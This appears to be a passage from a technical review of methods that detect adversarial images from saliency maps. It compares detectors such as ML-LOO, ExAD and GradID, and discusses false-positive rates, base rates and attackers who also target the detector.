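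None of these experiments measures how far a robust network's map spreads when an attack changes the predicted label, and the result is hard to predict. Robust networks are closer to linear, so a perturbation of a given size should change their gradients less. But fooling them usually takes a larger perturbation, and a map that starts out concentrated has more room to spread. A fair comparison would report the spatial entropy of the standard and robust networks' maps at the same ε and again at the smallest ε that fools each network, with the explained class held fixed.

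## Detecting attacked images from their maps

If attacks scatter saliency maps, the operator of a classifier might catch attacked images by checking how scattered their maps are. The simplest detector works like this:

1. Run the image through the classifier and note the predicted class.
2. Compute the saliency map for that class.
3. Measure the map's spread, for example its spatial entropy.
4. Flag the image if the result is above a threshold.

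The detector has no clean copy of the photograph to compare with, so it may not be able to detect an attack even if the attack raises the entropy of every map. Suppose an attack raises the entropy of a bird photograph's map from 15.0 to 15.3 bits, and the map of an unaltered market scene has an entropy of 15.4 bits. Any threshold low enough to flag the attacked bird photograph would also flag the unaltered market scene.

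### Overlapping scores

How well a detector works depends on how much the scores of clean and attacked images overlap, which the difference between the two averages does not show. The smallest rise in average entropy that Yap and colleagues report is 0.19 bits. They do not say how much the scores vary between images, so a detector based on that rise could be excellent or poor. The table shows three possibilities, under the assumption that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and ignoring the 15.61-bit ceiling.

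| Standard deviation (bits) | Attacked images caught at 5% false alarms | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 0.75 |

The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of clean images that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacked images but also raises this rate. An ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, while random guessing gives 0.5.

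A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates an operator would want. Yang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.964 for their detector, ML-LOO, in one test on CIFAR-10. It detected 96% of the attacked images at a false-positive rate of 10%, but only 12% at a rate of 1%.

### When attacks are rare

The usefulness of a flag also depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction $\pi$ of images are attacked, and the detector has detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of flagged images that are really attacked is

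$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, and the detector flags 90% of attacked images and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are attacked, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged images, or 1.8%, are attacked.

The same detector looks far better on a test set where half the images are attacked, because 95% of its flags are then correct. Such balanced test sets are still common. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses one, although it follows good practice by setting its threshold on separate clean images, with a target of 2% false alarms. With that false alarm rate and one attack per 1,000 images, only about 5% of flags would be correct even if the detector caught every attack. This may be acceptable if flagged users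 only have to submit another photograph, but not if their accounts are locked.

### Detectors that learn from attacked images

A detector can learn to distinguish clean from attacked images instead of relying on a single measure of spread. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier's training images, computed the input gradient for every clean and attacked image, and stacked each gradient on its image as extra colour channels. They then trained a second network to tell the clean stacks from the attacked ones. The ranges in the table cover FGSM, two iterated versions of it and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

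| Dataset | Clean images passed | Attacked images caught |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91–98% | 91–98% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 89–93% | 84–94% |

On the ImageNet photographs, the detector's false-positive rate was 7% to 11%. Its accuracy also depended on the strength of the attacks in its training data. On these photographs, it was 60% accurate when trained on the strongest FGSM perturbations and tested on the weakest, and 89% accurate the other way around.

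It is unclear how much the gradient contributes to these results. A simpler detector that used only the activity of the classifier's first layer caught 99.0% of attacked images. Zhang and colleagues added the gradient because an attacker could fool the simpler detector almost every time, and they hoped a map would be harder to fake.

*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Saito and Wang, 2019) detects attacked images from their SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Saito and Wang used integrated gradients to estimate these values for 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs, and held out a fifth of the data for testing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used the SHAP values to classify 99.81% to 99.87% of the test images correctly as clean or attacked. Logistic regression, a much simpler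 method, classified about 99% correctly.

These are the best figures for any map-based detector on ImageNet-sized photographs, but the test was narrow. Every attack used an iterated form of FGSM with an ε of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a detector might be able to detect perturbations that strong from the image alone. If the remaining errors were split evenly between clean and attacked images, and one image in 1,000 were attacked, about a third of the flagged images would be actual attacks.

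Saito and Wang found that attacked images had smaller SHAP values than clean ones. They suggest that the network has too little "evidence" for its wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that attacked images had more widely dispersed attributions, which usually means larger values. The results do not contradict each other, because the networks, attacks and attribution methods all differ, but a threshold that separates attacked from clean images in one setting could mislabel them in the other.

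### Dispersion and confidence

ML-LOO uses the leave-one-out attributions introduced earlier, which record how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls without input number $i$:

$$\phi_i = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image with input $i$ set to zero. Computing these values for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 extra runs of the network, one per input. The one-layer version of the detector then flags the image if the interquartile range of the values is above a threshold.

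The interquartile range does not depend on where the attributions lie in the image, so the success of ML-LOO is not evidence that attacks can be detected from how scattered the attributions are across the image.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-layer version fails on attacks that make the network highly confident in the wrong class. When the network is almost certain, its probabilities barely respond to changes in the class scores, so all the attributions are small and their interquartile range is narrow. The measure may therefore be partly detecting low confidence rather than an attack.

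Yang and colleagues address this by also looking at earlier layers. They argue that a high-confidence attack pulls the network's internal features away from those of the original image gradually across layers, so neurons in the middle layers should still show some uncertainty. The full detector measures how much each of these neurons responds when an input is set to zero, then calculates the interquartile range of each neuron's responses. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images combines these ranges. Including the middle layers requires no extra runs, because the network computes those layers anyway.

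The table gives detection rates for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-alarm rate. For the last column, Carlini-Wagner attacks were the only attacks in the detector's training data.

| Attack in the test | Trained on the same attack | Trained on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary Attack | 99% | 97% |
| JSMA | 82% | 91% |
| PGD | 98% | 48% |
| FGSM | 99% | 14% |

DeepFool, Boundary Attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that alters the label. JSMA changes influential pixels one after another until the label flips. These four attacks tend to stop near the decision boundary, while PGD and FGSM usually go well past it. The pattern suggests that the detector had learned to recognize images near the boundary more than attacked images in general.

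Training on a mixture of confidence levels left the detector with a different weakness. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 94% of high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attacks, but only 42% of mixed ones and 21% of low-confidence ones. Three rival detectors did worse in all these tests. The extra layers solved the problem they were meant to solve, but this version of the detector missed most attacks that end close to the decision boundary, where the one-layer measure works best.

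### Comparing a map with its class

Different objects have different maps, so a map that is normal for a forest may be abnormal for a shirt. Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ExAD*, therefore compare each map with the normal maps of the predicted class. If an attack makes a classifier label a sandal "shirt", the map for "shirt" should look unlike the maps of real shirts. One version of their detector needs no attacked images for training:

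1. For each class, compute the maps of clean images that the classifier labels correctly, using five different methods.
2. For each class and method, train an autoencoder on those maps. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it.
3. For a new image, compute the five maps for the predicted class and pass each one through the matching autoencoder.
4. Flag the image if the autoencoder rebuilds any of the five maps badly.

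On handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, this version caught 99% to 100% of the images from each of six attacks, with false-positive rates of 0.62% to 0.85%. If 1 image in 1,000 were attacked, only about one in nine flagged images would really be an attacked one. A second version, which learns from both normal and attacked maps, did about as well.

Vardhan and colleagues also tested MagNet, an earlier detector that passes the image itself through an autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, it caught between 76% and 100% of the images from each attack, with a false alarm rate of 4.25%. The maps therefore seem to improve detection, but only for the three Carlini-Wagner attacks and JSMA, because MagNet also caught every image from the other two. Those two used an ε of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit if pixels run from 0 to 1.

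Vardhan and colleagues planned to use six kinds of map. They dropped the plain gradient because they found its performance on their validation images "unacceptable", and kept gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and two methods that pass the class score back through the network using other rules. This counts against gradient saliency maps as a basis for detection, although they report no figures for the rejected method.

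Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, had more success with plain gradients. Like Vardhan and colleagues, they trained one autoencoder per class on maps of clean images. On handwritten digits with an ε of 0.1, their average AUC was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD. Their results may be better because they tested only on digits, whose black backgrounds and simple shapes probably make normal maps easier to learn. The different measures may also explain the gap. Ko and Lim reported AUCs, while Vardhan and colleagues allowed each autoencoder at most 0.2% false alarms on its validation images. A detector with an AUC of 0.96 may catch few attacks at a threshold that strict.

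### Changing the image and classifying it again

Other detectors use the map to alter the image, then check whether the predicted label changes. In *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and lay it faintly over the image. The label of a clean photograph should stay the same because the map should emphasise the subject, but the map of an attacked image may emphasise something else. They also swap the red and blue channels or subtract the image's average brightness to disturb the perturbation further.

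Their results for a VGG-16 network on ImageNet make it possible to separate the effect of the map from the effect of the other changes:

| Change to the image | Clean images that keep their label | FGSM caught | Carlini-Wagner caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map at 10% strength | 94.8% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| Map at 50% strength | 69.5% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Colour swap alone | 94.8% | 70.7% | 53.6% |
| Colour swap and map at 10% | 94.3% | 69.5% | 47.8% |
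| Brightness change alone | 93.7% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Brightness change and map at 10% | 93.7% | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The map adds little to detection. Combining it with the brightness change catches about six more Carlini-Wagner images per hundred and no more FGSM images. Combining it with the colour swap makes detection slightly worse. On its own, the map catches more than half of each kind of attack only at 30% strength or above, where it also changes the labels of at least 22% of clean images. Ye and colleagues left out their CIFAR-10 results, partly because Grad-CAM maps of such small images are poor.

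*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a wrong answer depends on a small, concentrated set of pixels, the opposite of a spread detector's premise. Its method ranks the pixels by integrated gradients, blacks out the highest-ranked ones, and flags the image if its label changes. On ImageNet, blacking out the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of 71% to 76% of FGSM and PGD images, 95% of DeepFool images and 97% of Carlini-Wagner images. It changed the label of at least 98% of images with visible patches, and most of the blacked-out pixels lay on the patch.

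The same treatment also changed the labels of 33% of clean images, a false-alarm rate too high for most uses. For dense attacks, the results are weak evidence of concentration, because an image just past the decision boundary may change its label after almost any disturbance. The Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images, which lie closest to the boundary, changed labels most often. Blacking out the same number of randomly chosen pixels would show whether the ranking matters.

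A retest of another detector of this type shows how misleading a detection rate can be without a false-positive rate. AmI, from 2018, works on face-recognition networks and uses no saliency map. It strengthens the neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses, weakens others, and flags the image if the predicted identity changes. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) found that AmI caught 19% to 66% of attacked images at its default setting, compared with published rates of 85% to 98%. They could match the published rates only by tuning one setting to each attack.

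AmI's original test set contained only attacked images, so it could not reveal false alarms. In Ma and Ye's test with Carlini-Wagner attacks, the tuned detector caught every image that fooled the network. It also flagged 92% (4,948 of 5,385) of the images from failed attacks, which the network still classified correctly and which Ma and Ye count as benign. At the default setting, it flagged only 10 of 4,251 such images.

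### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of these tests assume that the attacker is trying to fool only the classifier. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) classifies attackers by what they know about the detector. Attackers with no knowledge of it attack only the classifier. Those with limited knowledge know the detector's type and the features it uses, and those with perfect knowledge also know its design and training data.

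An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that the classifier mislabels but whose map looks normal. These goals are compatible because small perturbations can change a map almost arbitrarily without changing the prediction, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises. A detector that thresholds a single measure of spread, such as entropy, is especially vulnerable. Very different maps can have the same entropy, so the attacker does not have to imitate a particular one.

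Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker trying to evade detection would have to keep the image and its map consistent, and that the attacks available in 2018 could not do this directly. They did not test the claim, and later work on manipulating maps makes it less convincing. Yang and colleagues object that an attacker could fool the detection network and the classifier together, but they did not test their own detector, ML-LOO, against an attacker who targets it. Jha and colleagues say that existing attacks cannot fool both the classifier and their masking check, but the attacks they tested were not designed to fool the check. Ye and colleagues accept that an informed attacker could evade the colour swap, and offer the map as a second obstacle.

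The best-supported reply, from Vardhan and colleagues, is to use several kinds of map. They attacked the version of ExAD that learns from maps of both normal and attacked images, targeting one kind of map at a time. The part of the detector that used the targeted map usually failed. For example, it caught only 19% of the attacked images when the target was gradient × input. The detector's five parts together still caught 98.9% of those images, and 88.6% in the worst case.

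The protection comes from using maps of different types. Fooling one gradient-based method often fooled the other, but mostly left the remaining three working. Vardhan and colleagues tried to fool all five at once and failed, partly for practical reasons such as running out of memory. A failed attempt by a detector's designers is weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail too. Vardhan and colleagues also point out that someone could trigger a false alarm by disturbing the map of a correctly classified image.

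### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors often use the network's internal activity rather than a heatmap over the pixels. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between layers, and *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers detectors of internal activity from one network to another. *GradID* (2025) uses gradients, but with respect to the network's weights rather than the pixels. These gradients vary in fewer independent directions for attacked images, and *GradID* detects over 92% of attacks on CIFAR-10 by estimating the number of directions.

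That is lower than ExAD's 98% to 100% on the same dataset, but this does not show that maps work better, because the classifiers, attacks and thresholds all differ. A fair ranking would require testing every detector on the same attacks at the same false-positive rate. The type of attack alone makes a large difference. *AEGIS* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.918 over five types of attack, with 0.961 on FGSM and 0.942 on PGD. It did less well on patches, geometric distortions and functional attacks, which apply one transformation, such as a colour shift, to the whole image. The map-based detectors were mostly tested on FGSM, PGD and similar attacks, which were easier for *AEGIS* to detect.

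Testing has also become more rigorous. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD and then tests it on four other attacks, including AutoAttack. Like that paper, *A Few Large Shifts* and *GraphRectify* also test against attackers who target both the detector and the classifier. *GraphRectify* explains that this matters because such attackers can often bypass detectors that had looked reliable. *GradID* focuses on attackers who ignore the detector and lists this as a limitation. Of the map-based detectors described here, only ExAD has published results against attackers who know about the detector.

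Papers in this literature still use heatmaps as illustrations. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on medical scans, shows the heatmap of a chest X-ray with random noise and then with an attack added. The bright areas stay on the key regions with noise alone, but the attack disrupts them. This comparison suits a spread detector, but an operator would need to see how often this difference appears across many scans before setting a threshold.
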